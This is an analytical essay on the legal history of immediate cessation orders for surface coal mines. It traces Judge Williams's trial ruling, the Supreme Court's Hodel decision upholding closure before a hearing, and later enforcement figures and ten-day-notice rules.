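Williams also blocked the penalty provisions, but the Supreme Court considered the challenge to them premature, according to Justia's summary. In 1983, federal appeals courts upheld the escrow requirement in several cases. One involved Blackhawk Mining, a Kentucky company facing a $5,500 penalty after OSM notified it of three violations, according to the opinion on Justia. In another, the Seventh Circuit reasoned that the company would lose only the use of its money until it got a refund with interest, according to ELR's *B&M Coal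 Corp. v. Office of Surface Mining Reclamation & Enforcement* (1983).

That reasoning works less well for a company that can't raise the money at all. In *Graham v. Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement* (OpenJurist), a Pennsylvania mine operator told the Third Circuit that he could not afford to prepay. The court thought he had ample opportunity to challenge the penalty before paying. According to OSMRE's *coalex 123*, the court accepted that the prepayment requirement might in practice keep him out of court but did not consider this unconstitutional. A small operator that is short of cash, possibly because of the closure, could therefore lose its chance to contest a penalty before a judge.

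### Defying the order

If the operator does not fix the problem by the deadline in the order, OSM must add a penalty of at least $3,148 a day, up from the $750 originally set by the Act. OSM can charge it for at most 30 days per violation, which comes to $94,440 at the minimum rate. After that, it has another 30 days to take stronger action, such as starting proceedings against the mine's permit or seeking a court order.

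The operator of a very profitable mine might pay the penalties and keep digging. Criminal liability makes this much riskier. Anyone who fails or refuses to obey a cessation order faces up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. The Act extends these punishments to any corporate director, officer or agent who willfully and knowingly authorizes, orders or carries out the refusal. eCFR's *Individual Civil Penalties* also allows OSM to fine these people personally, up to the same maximum of $20,988 per violation.

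Williams objected that an operator could be convicted solely for defying an order it never had a chance to contest. The Act makes no exception for an order that a judge later overturns. An operator who is certain that the inspector was wrong would therefore take a serious risk by continuing to mine before a judge overturns the order.

The government can also stop the work without waiting for a prosecution. At the Secretary's request, the Attorney General can ask a federal district court for an injunction ordering the operator to obey the cessation order. The injunction lasts until all review of the cessation order is complete, unless the court changes or lifts it sooner. The government can also seek an injunction against an operator who refuses to let inspectors into the mine.

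## The trial court's evidence of wrongful closures

Judge Glen Williams tried the coal companies' lawsuit in Virginia. In January 1980 he forbade immediate cessation orders, largely because of what had happened to three companies, one of which had never received such an order.

### Paramount, Pittston and Black Creek

Paramount Mining Corporation received three cessation orders for significant, imminent environmental harm. It asked for speedy hearings and got them within twelve days. The administrative law judge largely canceled all three orders because the inspectors had issued them improperly. While the mine stood idle, heavy rain put 30 feet of water in its pits. Williams found that Paramount lost 5,000 tons of recoverable coal worth $160,000 and spent another $15,000 on engineers and lawyers.

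This is the companies' best example, because Paramount lost its coal even though it got its hearings well inside the Act's deadlines. But Williams did not explain why the company couldn't pump out the pits during the closure, or how much coal a working mine would have lost in the same rain.

The second case involved the Pittston Coal Company's Moss No. 3 plant, which prepared coal for sale. On October 23, 1978, the day the coal companies filed their lawsuit, an inspector closed the plant because he thought a dam holding coal slurry, the liquid waste from cleaning coal, was an imminent danger to the public. The closure put five hundred men out of work for two days. The inspector then came back and, according to Williams, admitted he had no valid reason for the order.

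A Pittston subsidiary had owned the waste dam that failed at Buffalo Creek less than seven years earlier. That may explain why an inspector would act quickly on another Pittston dam, but it doesn't excuse an order he could not justify.

In July 1978 an inspector cited Black Creek Mining, a company with six employees in Norton, Virginia, for piling overburden (the soil and rock above the coal) on a ledge left by earlier mining. He issued a notice of violation, not a cessation order, and assessed a $1,400 penalty. Black Creek had nowhere else to put the overburden and faced further penalties if it carried on, so it stopped mining.

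The department did not decide Black Creek's appeal until December, when it found that piling overburden there was legal and vacated both the notice and the penalty. By then the company had been unable to keep up payments on half a million dollars' worth of equipment, which its creditors eventually repossessed. Williams put the company's loss at $300,000, not counting lost production, and found that the episode had driven it out of business.

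After the ruling, an OSM official, Patrick Boggs, questioned this account in a sworn statement. Williams replied that the inspector in the case was in court when the evidence came out in February 1979, testified, and did not dispute it. Virginia officials added that a subcontractor, not Black Creek, was now mining the site.

Black Creek suffered the most of the three, but its failure is weak evidence against immediate cessation orders. It never received such an order, so requiring a hearing before each one would not have helped it. Its trouble was the slow review of a notice, which took about five months, compared with twelve days for Paramount's closures.

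### Why Williams objected

The government compared closing a mine to other actions officials had taken before a hearing, such as seizing spoiled food, a mislabeled vitamin product, or a rental yacht carrying marijuana. Williams thought this comparison overlooked what the owner stood to lose. He had first made the point in *Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association, Inc. v. Andrus* (1979), a preliminary ruling in the same lawsuit. The yacht's owner could rent another and would get the first one back intact. If the government collected too much tax, it could return the money with interest. But a closed mine deteriorates as machinery rusts, water collects and slopes slide, and the owner still owes the lenders.

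Williams added in 1980 that even a strip mine with five workers used at least half a million dollars' worth of equipment, which most such operators bought on credit. A company that missed one payment could therefore lose its machines, and with them its business, before anyone decided whether the inspector had been right.

Williams's second objection was to the inspector's discretion. He thought the definitions of imminent danger and environmental harm were well designed to protect people and land, but said they "basically leave the ultimate decision up to the individual inspector." After hearing about Paramount and Pittston, he did not trust inspectors to judge well. He wrote that "the power to regulate is also the power to destroy" and called the evidence of how inspectors enforced the Act "shocking."

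To decide whether the Constitution required a hearing first, he used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about ending a man's disability benefits. Under *Mathews*, a court weighs three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and the probable value of extra safeguards
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of providing those safeguards

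On the first factor, Williams acknowledged that the operators' interest was only financial, but he thought the harm could be irreparable, since a small mining business might fail after losing even one day's work. On the second, he relied on the unjustified orders. On the third, he accepted that the public had a strong interest in stopping real dangers, but he saw no reason why a federal judge or an administrative law judge could not hear the matter on two hours' notice, so the government had little to lose by waiting. He added that his own court could hear urgent matters within hours, even though it had the heaviest weighted caseload per judge in the country.

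The Act's definition of imminent danger supports this argument, because it covers harm that is still days or weeks away. A two-hour delay would rarely matter at the seeping dam, but it could matter a great deal if blasting were about to throw rock onto a road. Williams was also generalizing from his own courtroom. He offered no evidence that judges in other coal districts could move as fast, or that an inspector could find a lawyer and prepare a case in two hours.

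### What Williams barred and what he allowed

When the government asked Williams to suspend his ruling during its appeal, he refused, but he clarified what OSM could still do.

| OSM's power | After the ruling |
|---|---|
| Closing a mine without a prior hearing | Barred until Congress gave inspectors more objective criteria |
| Closing a mine after a timely hearing | Allowed |
| Issuing a notice of violation | Allowed |
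| Imposing a civil penalty | Allowed only with a timely hearing |
| Suspending or revoking a permit | Allowed |
| Having the Attorney General seek a court injunction | Allowed |

The bar on closures covered orders for missed deadlines as well as for imminent danger. On other constitutional grounds, Williams blocked the requirement to restore steep slopes to their approximate original contour and ruled that the ban on mining near roads, homes and cemeteries was an unconstitutional taking of property.

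The trial judge left open the possibility of closing mines without a hearing. He thought the Act would adequately protect operators once Congress supplied more objective criteria, except that he wanted the Secretary to answer a request for temporary relief from a closure within 24 hours instead of five days. He also suggested a 24-hour limit for requests involving notices of violation, where the Act required only that the Secretary act "expeditiously," and wanted operators to be able to challenge a refusal in federal court, as they already could with closures.

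Williams did not suggest what more objective criteria would look like, and they would be hard to write. Congress could have told inspectors to close any mine whose dam held water above a fixed level. An inspector could apply that rule by measuring the water, but it would close some mines with sound dams and leave open a mine with a weak dam that held less water. It would also not cover hazards that Congress had not foreseen.

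### The courts that disagreed

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia had already upheld the closure power in *In Re Surface Mining Regulation Litigation* (1978). The case combined 24 lawsuits against OSM's interim regulations, and the plaintiffs included the state of Virginia and the mining association that later sued before Williams. Judge Flannery used an older test from the Supreme Court's *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972). He asked whether a closure served an important public interest, whether there was a special need for very prompt action, and whether a government official made the decision under a narrowly drawn law.

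Flannery thought the Act passed on all three counts. An inspector could close a mine only when the danger was imminent, and the definitions were specific enough to limit mistakes. The Supreme Court had accepted criteria that were no more precise, including one that let officials seize products they thought "dangerous to health." Flannery also thought the later hearings were prompt enough. He calculated that an operator would wait at most 60 days for a full hearing and decision, even if the operator used all 30 days allowed for applying.

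Williams gave several reasons for departing from this ruling. Flannery had judged the Act as Congress designed it, before there was much evidence of how inspectors would use it. He had not considered the penalties that came with a closure and, in Williams's view, had paid too little attention to what operators stood to lose. He was also plainly wrong to assume that section 521(a)(3) authorized only notices of violation, since it also authorizes closures for missed deadlines.

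In 1979 Williams had complained that the government could not point to any case in which federal officials had stopped people from using their own land without a hearing. Yet Flannery had cited *Sink v. Morton*, in which the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court above Williams, upheld an order withdrawing miners from a coal mine under federal mine safety law. The comparison is imperfect, because the safety provision required repeated violations and the Fourth Circuit did not expressly consider whether the provision's criteria were specific enough. But it is much closer than the seizure of a yacht, and Williams did not discuss *Sink* in 1979 or 1980.

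Five months after Williams ruled, Judge Robert Taylor reached the opposite result in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee. The operators in *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980) also complained that inspectors behaved capriciously, but Taylor saw no need for further evidence. In his view, Congress had deliberately weighed public safety and the environment against the operators' economic rights, and due process required only a hearing shortly after the order if none had been held before it. He thought the plaintiffs had no chance of winning and dismissed the case. He cited Williams's ruling only for its rejection of a different claim, that the Act treated mountainous areas unequally.

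An appeals court had also reversed Williams once already. On February 14, 1979, a day after hearing witnesses, he issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the Secretary from enforcing sections 502 to 522 of the Act against the plaintiffs by any means, including notices of violation. He reasoned that the companies faced so much more harm than the government that they did not have to show they would probably win. He nevertheless commented that closing a mine without a hearing was "a flagrant violation" of the Fifth Amendment. A student note in the Indiana Law Review, *The Constitutionality of the Federal Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act*, called this comment gratuitous.

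In August 1979 the Fourth Circuit lifted the injunction in its own *Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association, Inc. v. Andrus* (1979). It held that Williams had used a test meant for private lawsuits instead of the Act's stricter test for temporary relief, which required the companies to show they would probably win. It also faulted him for ignoring the Act's remedies for operators and Congress's findings about the damage done by surface mining. But it did not decide whether closures without a prior hearing were constitutional, so Williams could reach the same conclusion again after the trial.

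### How much the examples prove

The trial showed that inspectors made mistakes and that a mistake could be expensive, but not how often mistakes happened. Paramount and Pittston together account for four orders, and Williams did not state in 1980 how many orders inspectors had issued in total.

In his 1979 ruling, Williams found that federal inspectors had issued 35 cessation orders, apparently in southwest Virginia. This is the closest available figure to a total. If the four bad orders were among the 35, at least 11 percent of the orders were wrong.

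That figure could be too low for immediate cessation orders, because the 35 may include closures for missed deadlines. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 4,562 closure orders under an earlier mine health and safety law between January 1972 and September 1975. Inspectors had issued 2,353 of them for imminent danger and most of the rest because operators had not complied with violation notices. If OSM's orders split the same way, about 18 of the 35 were for imminent danger or harm, and four bad orders would be 22 percent of those. Some bad orders may also have gone unappealed, since an operator who could satisfy the inspector in a day had little reason to hire a lawyer.

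However, Williams did not date Paramount's orders. If they came after February 1979, they belong in a later and larger total. The examples also came from companies that were trying to have the law struck down, so they had good reason to present their worst cases. A rate for one part of Virginia also may not hold elsewhere. *Constructing a Regulatory Bureaucracy* (Shover, Clelland and Lynxwiler, 1982), a study of OSM's first five years, found that the agency generally enforced its rules strictly but that one of its five regional offices was more willing to negotiate.

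The claim that closures ruined companies also weakened between the two rulings. In 1979 Williams wrote that cessation orders had put some companies out of business even though later hearings cleared them. In 1980 he referred to one such case without naming the company. The only ruined company he named was Black Creek.

There was also evidence that inspectors closed too few mines. In a footnote, Williams described a deep mine that had released black water into the Powell River and killed a great many fish. Federal and state inspectors knew about it, but nobody ordered the mine to stop. Williams inferred from the government's questions to witnesses that the inspectors had held back because a closure would have put 500 to 1,000 people out of work. He took the incident as a sign that protecting the environment seldom requires an immediate shutdown. It can equally be taken as a sign that inspectors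 failed to close a mine when the Act required it.

A former inspector gives a similar account on the blog of Appalachian Voices, an environmental group. He recalls that OSM's head of enforcement at first asked field staff not to issue any cessation orders, while acting in front of operators as though they could. This is one man's recollection, but it fits poorly with Williams's picture of bureaucrats closing businesses "at their whim." Williams also called the possible fines exceedingly harsh, but Shover and colleagues found that the fines OSM imposed were relatively small and that it collected only 20 percent of the total.

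Even a reliable error rate would not have settled the *Mathews* test, which also depends on how much an extra safeguard would help. Williams had no evidence that a hearing on two hours' notice would have prevented these mistakes. Pittston's inspector took two days to change his mind. A judge who heard him on the first afternoon, with a slurry dam above the valley and no engineer's report, might well have believed him.

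## Why the Supreme Court upheld closure before a hearing

Judge Williams stopped immediate cessation orders because of how inspectors had used them in Virginia. At the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Marshall instead asked whether the procedure Congress had written was incapable of giving mine operators due process. A handful of bad orders would be very weak evidence that it was, even if they ruined a coal company.

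By then, only closures for imminent danger or environmental harm were still at issue. Williams's original ban had also covered closures for missed deadlines, but Marshall noted in footnote 43 that a supplemental order had exempted them.

Closure before a hearing got no attention at oral argument. Peter Buscemi, who represented the Secretary of the Interior, put due process last on his list of topics and never reached it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript. He brought up Buffalo Creek only to show how surface mining affects interstate commerce, and a justice asked whether the loss of lives was really a Commerce Clause issue. Virginia's attorney general spent most of his time on the state's right to plan its own communities. Marshall presumably based this part of the opinion on the written briefs and the trial record.

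### The argument in six steps

Marshall's reasoning on closures takes up pages 298 to 303 of the opinion. In order, it runs as follows:

1. Due process ordinarily requires "some kind of hearing" before the government deprives someone of a significant property interest.
2. In an emergency, officials may act first and hear the owner afterwards.
3. Protecting public health and safety is "a paramount governmental interest" that justifies acting first.
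4. Immediate cessation orders deal with situations in which officials must act swiftly to protect the public.
5. The Act and OSM's regulations define those situations specifically enough to control inspectors and reduce the risk of mistaken closures.
6. After a closure, the operator gets a prompt and adequate hearing and can then go to court.

Williams objected to the criteria, but he also argued that most threats to the public or the environment do not demand an immediate closure, and that closing a business harms its owner in a different way from seizing a yacht or a batch of vitamins. Marshall was not quite right to say that Williams had objected only to the criteria and had not disputed the principles behind the emergency exception.

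### The emergency exception

Nobody disputed that a hearing ordinarily comes first. To justify an exception, Marshall cited eight earlier cases, several of which had little to do with emergencies in the ordinary sense. One concerned tax collection, another concerned rent control, and a third concerned a rental yacht that had carried marijuana. These cases establish that the government may sometimes act before a hearing, but not why it may do so at a coal mine. A 1908 case about contaminated food in Chicago is a much closer precedent, and Marshall relied on it again when he discussed public health.

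He did not directly answer Williams's point about closing a whole business, but two of the cases he cited support his conclusion. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Supreme Court considered eleven seizures of Nutrilite, a food supplement. Nobody claimed it was harmful. Officials objected to the sales booklet, an early version of which listed ailments from hay fever to deafness that Nutrilite had supposedly cured or relieved. Justice William O. Douglas accepted that multiple seizures could do irreparable damage to a business, but he upheld the power to make them because the owner would get a full hearing in court afterwards.

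In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Federal Home Loan Bank Administration's decision to put a conservator in charge of the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association without notice or a hearing. Justice Robert Jackson called this "a drastic procedure" but accepted it as customary in banking, because an institution could not keep its credit while officials investigated it. The comparison with mining is limited, because a conservator's job is to preserve the association's assets, whereas a closed mine may fill with water.

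### Danger to people and harm to streams

An inspector can close a mine to protect people or the environment, and Marshall's argument is much stronger when the closure protects people. He mentioned the environment when he described the closure power as an accommodation between the companies' wish to be heard and the government's interest in preventing harm. After that he justified the power only by public health and safety, the interest he called paramount and his reason for thinking that officials had to act swiftly. He never explained why environmental damage that endangers no one, such as a muddied trout stream with no houses nearby, would justify closing a mine without a hearing.

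The omission matters because the three Paramount orders, which Williams had relied on, were all for environmental harm. Marshall might have filled the gap with Douglas's reasoning in *Ewing*. Douglas thought Congress should decide which harms were serious enough for summary action, so he saw no constitutional reason why Congress could not extend it from public health to consumer protection, even for a harmless product. By the same reasoning, Congress could decide that damage to land and water is serious enough too. But a court that reasons this way defers to Congress on how important the interest is, and no longer requires it to be paramount.

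Whether officials must act swiftly depends on the closure, because an imminent danger under the Act can be minutes or months away. If a dam might hold for weeks, waiting two hours for a judge would rarely matter. But a full dispute between engineers would probably take longer, and people could be living below the unrepaired dam while it went on.

The companies were attacking the procedure itself, so Marshall had to show only that a prior hearing would come too late in some cases, not in every case.

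### How specific the criteria are

Williams objected mainly that the definitions left the decision to the individual inspector. Marshall replied that they were, "if anything," more specific than the criteria in other laws that courts had upheld. Besides *Ewing* and *Fahey*, he cited *Air East, Inc. v. National Transportation Safety Board* (Weis, 1975), an airline's federal appeals court case about the Federal Aviation Administration's emergency powers.

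GAO's *Emergency Revocations* explains how the agency can use those powers to revoke an airline's operating certificate. The order takes effect immediately, before the airline can contest it. An appeal does not suspend the order, but the National Transportation Safety Board must schedule a hearing within seven days.

| Case | What officials must find | What can happen before a hearing |
|---|---|---|
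| *Ewing* | Probable cause to believe that a product is "dangerous to health," or that its labeling is fraudulent or would materially mislead buyers to their harm | The government seizes the goods |
| *Fahey* | Any of ten grounds, including management that is "unsafe or unfit" and "imminent danger of becoming impaired" | A conservator takes over the association |
| *Air East* | An "emergency requiring immediate action" on air safety | The airline loses its certificate |
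| *Hodel* | Substantial physical harm that could reasonably be expected before abatement, or significant, imminent environmental harm | The mine stops work |

Marshall was right about the wording of the imminent-danger test. A mine inspector must compare how soon the harm could happen with how long the repair would take, and decide whether a rational person would accept the danger in the meantime, while an aviation official only has to recognize an emergency. The mining test also gives the operator something definite to contest. An engineer's report can show that the inspector misjudged the repair time, but a finding that managers are "unfit" is much harder to disprove.

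The claim is weaker for environmental harm, which OSM's regulation treats as significant if it is "appreciable and not immediately reparable." The word "appreciable" seems to limit an inspector's discretion no more than "dangerous to health" limits a food and drug official's.

OSM, not Congress, wrote that definition, but Marshall counted the regulations as well as the Act. *Fahey* supports him. All ten grounds for appointing a conservator came from regulations, and Jackson commented only that explicit standards in the statute might have been desirable. An agency can therefore supply precision that a statute lacks. However, Jackson found the banking regulations explicit enough "against the background of custom," because supervisors in many states had long appointed conservators on similar grounds. OSM, by contrast, was a new agency applying a new definition.

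Marshall's comparison also leaves out who applied the criteria. In *Ewing*, senior food and drug officials, including the commissioner, made the findings, and the government could not seize anything until the Attorney General agreed to sue. Douglas stressed that the officials' finding "has no effect in and of itself." At a mine, a single inspector makes the finding and orders work to stop. Vague criteria are riskier when one person can act on them alone, so the mining law arguably needed tighter definitions than the drug law.

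### Whether overturned orders show that review works

Williams treated Paramount's canceled orders as evidence that the criteria had failed, but Marshall thought they demonstrated "the efficacy of the review procedures." He reasoned that mistakes happen in every regulatory program and that the reviewers had caught them in this case.

This argument has some merit, since Paramount did get quick hearings and largely won them. A system in which operators always lost would be more worrying. But successful appeals don't show that the criteria for closing mines are sound, even if they show that review is working. If inspectors were wrong nine times out of ten, judges would overturn more orders and review would appear even more effective.

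The judge could let Paramount mine again, but he couldn't return the coal it lost when rain filled the pits. Marshall noted that the company had suffered "significant losses" but gave no figures and did not discuss them further.

Marshall's implicit answer is that due process guarantees a fair procedure, not a correct result. He wrote that the relevant question was whether the statutory procedure was "incapable of affording due process," not whether an inspector should have issued a particular order. That answers the companies' facial challenge, but it is a less satisfying reply to Williams, who objected that a small company could suffer irreparable harm before the hearing. A later hearing can prevent further losses, but it is adequate only if it is fair to make the operator bear the earlier ones.

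Marshall also called the hearings prompt without saying how long a delay would be too long. The mining procedure compares fairly well with the others he cited. The regulations in *Fahey* gave the association fourteen days to demand a hearing, while a mine operator can ask for temporary relief immediately and must get an answer within five days. But the Secretary can refuse that relief without a hearing, so an operator who relies on the informal hearing could wait up to 30 days.

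### Footnote 46

In footnote 46, Marshall limited his argument about mistakes. He wrote that a "different case might be presented" if a review of an agency's use of a summary procedure revealed "a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action." Without this limit, an agency could keep closing mines for bad reasons and cite each reversal as proof that the system worked.

He wrote that three Virginia orders overturned on appeal were "far from sufficient" to establish a pattern. He did not mention the Pittston closure, which the inspector had abandoned before any appeal, but a fourth bad order would hardly have changed the result.

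Marshall's footnote gave no number or percentage that would amount to a pattern. He also didn't say whether frequent honest mistakes would count, or whether officials would have to misuse the power deliberately. "Abuse" suggests bad faith, but an inspector can act arbitrarily without it. Nor did he say what a court should do if someone proved a pattern. It might block the closure power altogether, or only until the agency changed its practices.

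An operator would probably need evidence from across the agency, because the footnote refers to the agency's "administration" of the procedure. The total number of orders would matter as much as the number of wrongful ones, since three wrongful closures out of five would be a much worse record than three out of five hundred. Williams's ruling, which Marshall was reviewing, did not give a total.

Jackson had raised a similar problem in his dissent in *Ewing*. The trial court had found that the government filed lawsuits in widely separated parts of the country to harass Nutrilite's distributor and damage its business before any trial. Jackson assumed that the drug law was valid on its face, but thought officials might have misused it so badly that they denied the company due process. He complained that the majority had passed over this issue "in silence." Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with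 the majority on the constitutional and statutory questions, but dissented because he could not answer Jackson's objection.

Jackson had taken the same care three years earlier in his majority opinion in *Fahey*, where he did not rule out a remedy if officials "maliciously, wantonly, and without cause" destroyed a financial institution's credit. Footnote 46 doesn't cite either passage, but it similarly separates whether a power is valid from how officials use it.

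### The factors Marshall did not weigh

In discussing closures, Marshall placed immediate cessation orders within an existing exception for emergencies, then checked that the criteria and the later hearings were adequate. He did not work through the three *Mathews* factors, on which Williams had based his ruling. His reference to "the risk of erroneous deprivation" echoes the *Mathews* test, but he did not weigh that risk against anything.

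As a result, Marshall never discussed Williams's most practical proposal, that inspectors go before a judge on two hours' notice. Under *Mathews*, a court would have to ask how many mistakes such a hearing would prevent and how much trouble it would cause. Marshall could have found good reasons to reject the proposal, since Williams had little evidence that it would work. But he didn't explain why an inspector can't wait two hours when the danger is weeks away.

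Marshall would also have had to address the harm a closure can do to a small company if he had worked through the factors. Williams thought losing even one day's work might ruin some operators. If so, that was a strong point in their favor, though a court could still give more weight to the lives of people living below a dam.

### "Where only property rights are concerned"

Marshall supported his view of official mistakes with a passage from *Ewing*. Douglas wrote there that officials may abuse any discretion, but that due process does not require a court to review the matter before they act. It is enough, "where only property rights are concerned," that the owner gets a hearing and a judicial decision at some stage. Douglas cited three earlier cases for this rule, including the ones on tax collection and rent control.

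The rule favors the government because "at some stage" sets no deadline. But it applies only when only property is at stake. Marshall quoted this condition without discussing it, evidently because he thought a mine closure met it. The condition would matter if an order also affected something else, such as speech, and an order to halt an AI training run might do that.

Even a mine closure does not fit the condition perfectly, because defying an immediate cessation order is a crime that can lead to prison, as Williams had pointed out. Marshall did not respond to this in his discussion of due process. He might have said that an operator who obeys the order risks only money, so the closure itself affects only property.

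The owner in *Ewing* also had more protection than the opinion's broad language suggests. The government had to file a lawsuit to seize the vitamins, so a court was involved from the start. A mine operator who wants a judge to review a closure normally has to go through the Interior Department first and then file the lawsuit itself.

### The five-day period and the penalties

Marshall also restored the five-day limit for answering requests for temporary relief, which Williams had cut to 24 hours. He noted that five days was a maximum, and that nothing in the trial record indicated that the Secretary had taken that long or would do so. The companies had not identified an operator harmed by the wait, shown that five days was generally unreasonable, or offered evidence that the department could answer faster.

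Williams's one practical reason for the change was that five days might be crucial to a mine's survival, especially since the request could take time to reach the Secretary. But his evidence about speed concerned his own court, not the Interior Department. Marshall concluded that Williams had substituted "a judicial policy preference" for the scheme Congress adopted. An operator who could prove that the wait had put it out of business would have a stronger case than the one before the Court.

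Marshall found the challenge to the civil penalty procedures premature, so he did not decide whether they were constitutional. The companies had not alleged that OSM had assessed penalties against any of them, and Williams had not found that the procedures had harmed any of them. Marshall thought Williams should not have ruled on the issue without a concrete dispute.

This is hard to reconcile with Williams's finding that a penalty, and the threat of more, helped put Black Creek Mining out of business. Marshall did not mention Black Creek when he called the challenge premature. Perhaps it was not one of the 63 companies in the lawsuit, or perhaps he discounted the penalty because the department had canceled it. Either explanation would be consistent with his conclusion.

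### The vote and the separate opinions

Seven justices joined Justice Marshall's opinion, and Justice Rehnquist concurred only in the judgment. The Environmental Law Reporter described the Court as unanimous, which is true only of the result. Three justices wrote separately, and none of them discussed closures or hearings.

Rehnquist thought Congress had stretched its authority over commerce to the "nth degree" but that earlier decisions compelled him to accept the Act. He objected to Marshall's statement that Congress may regulate an activity if it has a rational basis for finding that the activity "affects" interstate commerce, because he thought the effect had to be substantial. Chief Justice Warren Burger largely agreed with Rehnquist but joined Marshall's opinion because he read it as requiring a substantial effect.

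Justice Lewis Powell wrote mainly about compensation. He called the Act "extraordinarily intrusive" and thought Congress had poorly understood its effects on the steep coal counties of western Virginia. He wrote that restoring a mountainside could cost more than the coal was worth and would often make the land less valuable. But the companies had not identified any particular property that the government had taken, so he agreed that it was too early to decide whether anyone was owed compensation. Owners could still bring such claims when the government enforced the Act against them.

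Eight justices supported the part of the opinion that allowed closing a mine before a hearing. Rehnquist, who voted separately, expressed no view on it, so his vote isn't evidence of disagreement on that point.

### What the Court decided

The Court held that the procedure for immediate cessation orders is valid on its face. Congress may let an inspector close a mine before a hearing if the law limits this power to urgent dangers, defines them with reasonable precision and gives the operator a prompt hearing afterwards. The Court sent the case back with instructions to dissolve Williams's injunction, so OSM could use the power again.

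After the ruling, an operator can still use the Act's review procedures to argue that the inspector misjudged the danger. It can also challenge a particular closure on constitutional grounds, for example if the department did not hold a prompt hearing. The Environmental Law Reporter predicted in 1981 that due process arguments would rarely succeed, because the Court had approved the Act's review procedures.

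The Court also did not decide whether the closures Williams described had been lawful. They had already ended, so neither Paramount nor Pittston needed a Supreme Court ruling to reopen its operations.

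## How the power has been used and challenged since 1981

Although *Hodel* restored the closure power, OSM's inspectors now seldom use it, mainly because most coal states enforce the law themselves. State inspectors close mines far more often, usually because an operator has missed a deadline rather than because of imminent danger.

### How often inspectors close mines

In 2000, inspectors from the Office of Surface Mining (OSM) made 2,099 site visits in the 24 states with primacy and issued two immediate cessation orders, both in Alabama, according to the agency's state-by-state table. OSM counted one such order in 2,542 inspections for 1999. For 1997, it listed three in Oklahoma, where it had made only 85 inspections.

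These tables cover only federal oversight of the states. They leave out every order that state inspectors issued, as well as Tennessee, where OSM itself was the regulator.

OSMRE's annual report for fiscal 2020 counts state and federal enforcement together. Inspectors made 61,642 inspections and issued 70 immediate cessation orders for imminent danger or harm, or one for every 881 inspections. They also issued 4,048 notices of violation. Another 1,760 cessation orders went to operators who had failed to correct a violation in time, about 25 times the number of immediate orders.

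| Where | Inspections, 2020 | Immediate cessation orders | Inspections per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | 17,297 | 29 | 596 |
| Pennsylvania | 9,583 | 21 | 456 |
| Tennessee (OSM is the regulator) | 637 | 9 | 71 |
| Virginia | 3,276 | 4 | 819 |
| West Virginia | 22,058 | 4 | 5,515 |
| Everywhere else | 8,791 | 3 | 2,930 |

OSM's own inspectors in Tennessee used the power much more readily than state inspectors did elsewhere. The difference might mean federal inspectors are stricter, but nine orders is a small number, and Tennessee's operators seem to have been in more trouble generally. They also received 78 closure orders for missed deadlines, about one for every eight inspections.

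The difference between Pennsylvania and West Virginia is harder to explain. Both have old coalfields with houses close to the mines, but Pennsylvania issued orders at twelve times West Virginia's rate. West Virginia's rate has since risen. In the year to June 2024, its inspectors issued 38 immediate cessation orders in 19,138 inspections, according to OSMRE's evaluation of the state's program. The danger can't have grown tenfold in four years, so the state probably changed how it enforces the law or classifies its orders. Some of the 38 may have gone to operators without a valid permit, since the rules treat unpermitted mining as imminent environmental harm.

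A low number of orders could mean that dangers are rare or that inspectors are reluctant to issue orders. OSMRE's West Virginia report gives some reason to suspect reluctance. State records for the same year show 197 incidents in which mining harmed something outside a permit area. Ten had a major effect on people and 29 on water. But a major effect doesn't necessarily mean that further harm was imminent when an inspector arrived. After a landslide, for example, the slope may already have settled.

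The figures are also little help to an operator trying to prove the "pattern of abuse" that Marshall mentioned in footnote 46. OSM's tables for 1999 and 2000 exclude orders that the agency or a judge later vacated, which are the ones an operator would need to count.

### Ten-day notices and the 2026 rule

OSM's inspectors find many violations that never lead to a federal order. In the year to June 2024, they identified 333 violations at West Virginia mines. Operators corrected some while OSM was still involved, the state had already cited others, and OSM left the rest to the state.

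If OSM thinks a state has not dealt with a violation properly, it sends a ten-day notice. It must accept the state's answer unless that answer is arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of the state's discretion, so it cannot step in merely because it disagrees. It sent eight such notices in West Virginia that year. Its report also lists two immediate cessation orders among its own inspection results, so the federal power is still sometimes used in states with primacy.

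Federal inspectors now carry out a small share of inspections nationally. In fiscal 2023, the states with primacy carried out 55,789 inspections and OSM carried out 1,114, according to OSMRE's budget request for 2025. OSM received eight citizen complaints that year and issued one ten-day notice.

Imminent harm is an exception, because a dam could fail before the state replies. Under OSM's 2023 proposal, which appears in Justia's *Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement April 2023* (2023), adequate proof of the danger was enough for an immediate federal inspection. In the Federal Register in 2026, OSM described the exception as also depending on the state's failure to act.

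OSM goes much further in its budget request, telling Congress that if a citizen alleges imminent harm, the inspector "must issue an immediate cessation order." That can't be right, because under the Act a citizen's allegation can prompt a federal inspection, but closure depends on what the inspector finds.

The neighbor may also struggle to get that far. OSM needs only "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law to send a ten-day notice, but it needs adequate proof of danger to skip the notice. A homeowner who smells gas has reason to believe something is wrong, but proving it may take a gas meter, the mine's maps and a hydrologist, which a federal inspection would provide.

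OSM's latest rule on ten-day notices, which took effect on March 23, 2026, affects how quickly a complaint reaches a federal inspector but does not change the closure rule. Under the 2024 version, OSM could not use a state's unpublished records when deciding whether a complaint gave it reason to believe there was a violation. It now considers any readily available information, including what the state tells it. Anyone requesting a federal inspection must notify the state first or at the same time, and must explain why they think the state has not acted. The alleged violation must also be at a surface mining site; OSM had been getting complaints about a blocked storm drain, a landfill and a clay mine.

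OSM supported the change with its own figures. Under the 2020 rule, which the new one largely restores, it received about 16 complaints a year and issued three or fewer notices in response. Under the 2024 rule it received about 23 and issued 13. Federal inspections and enforcement actions stayed about the same, and in most of the resolved cases OSM found that the state had already acted or had a good reason not to. OSM concluded that the 2024 rule had mainly produced paperwork, but acknowledged that the sample was small.

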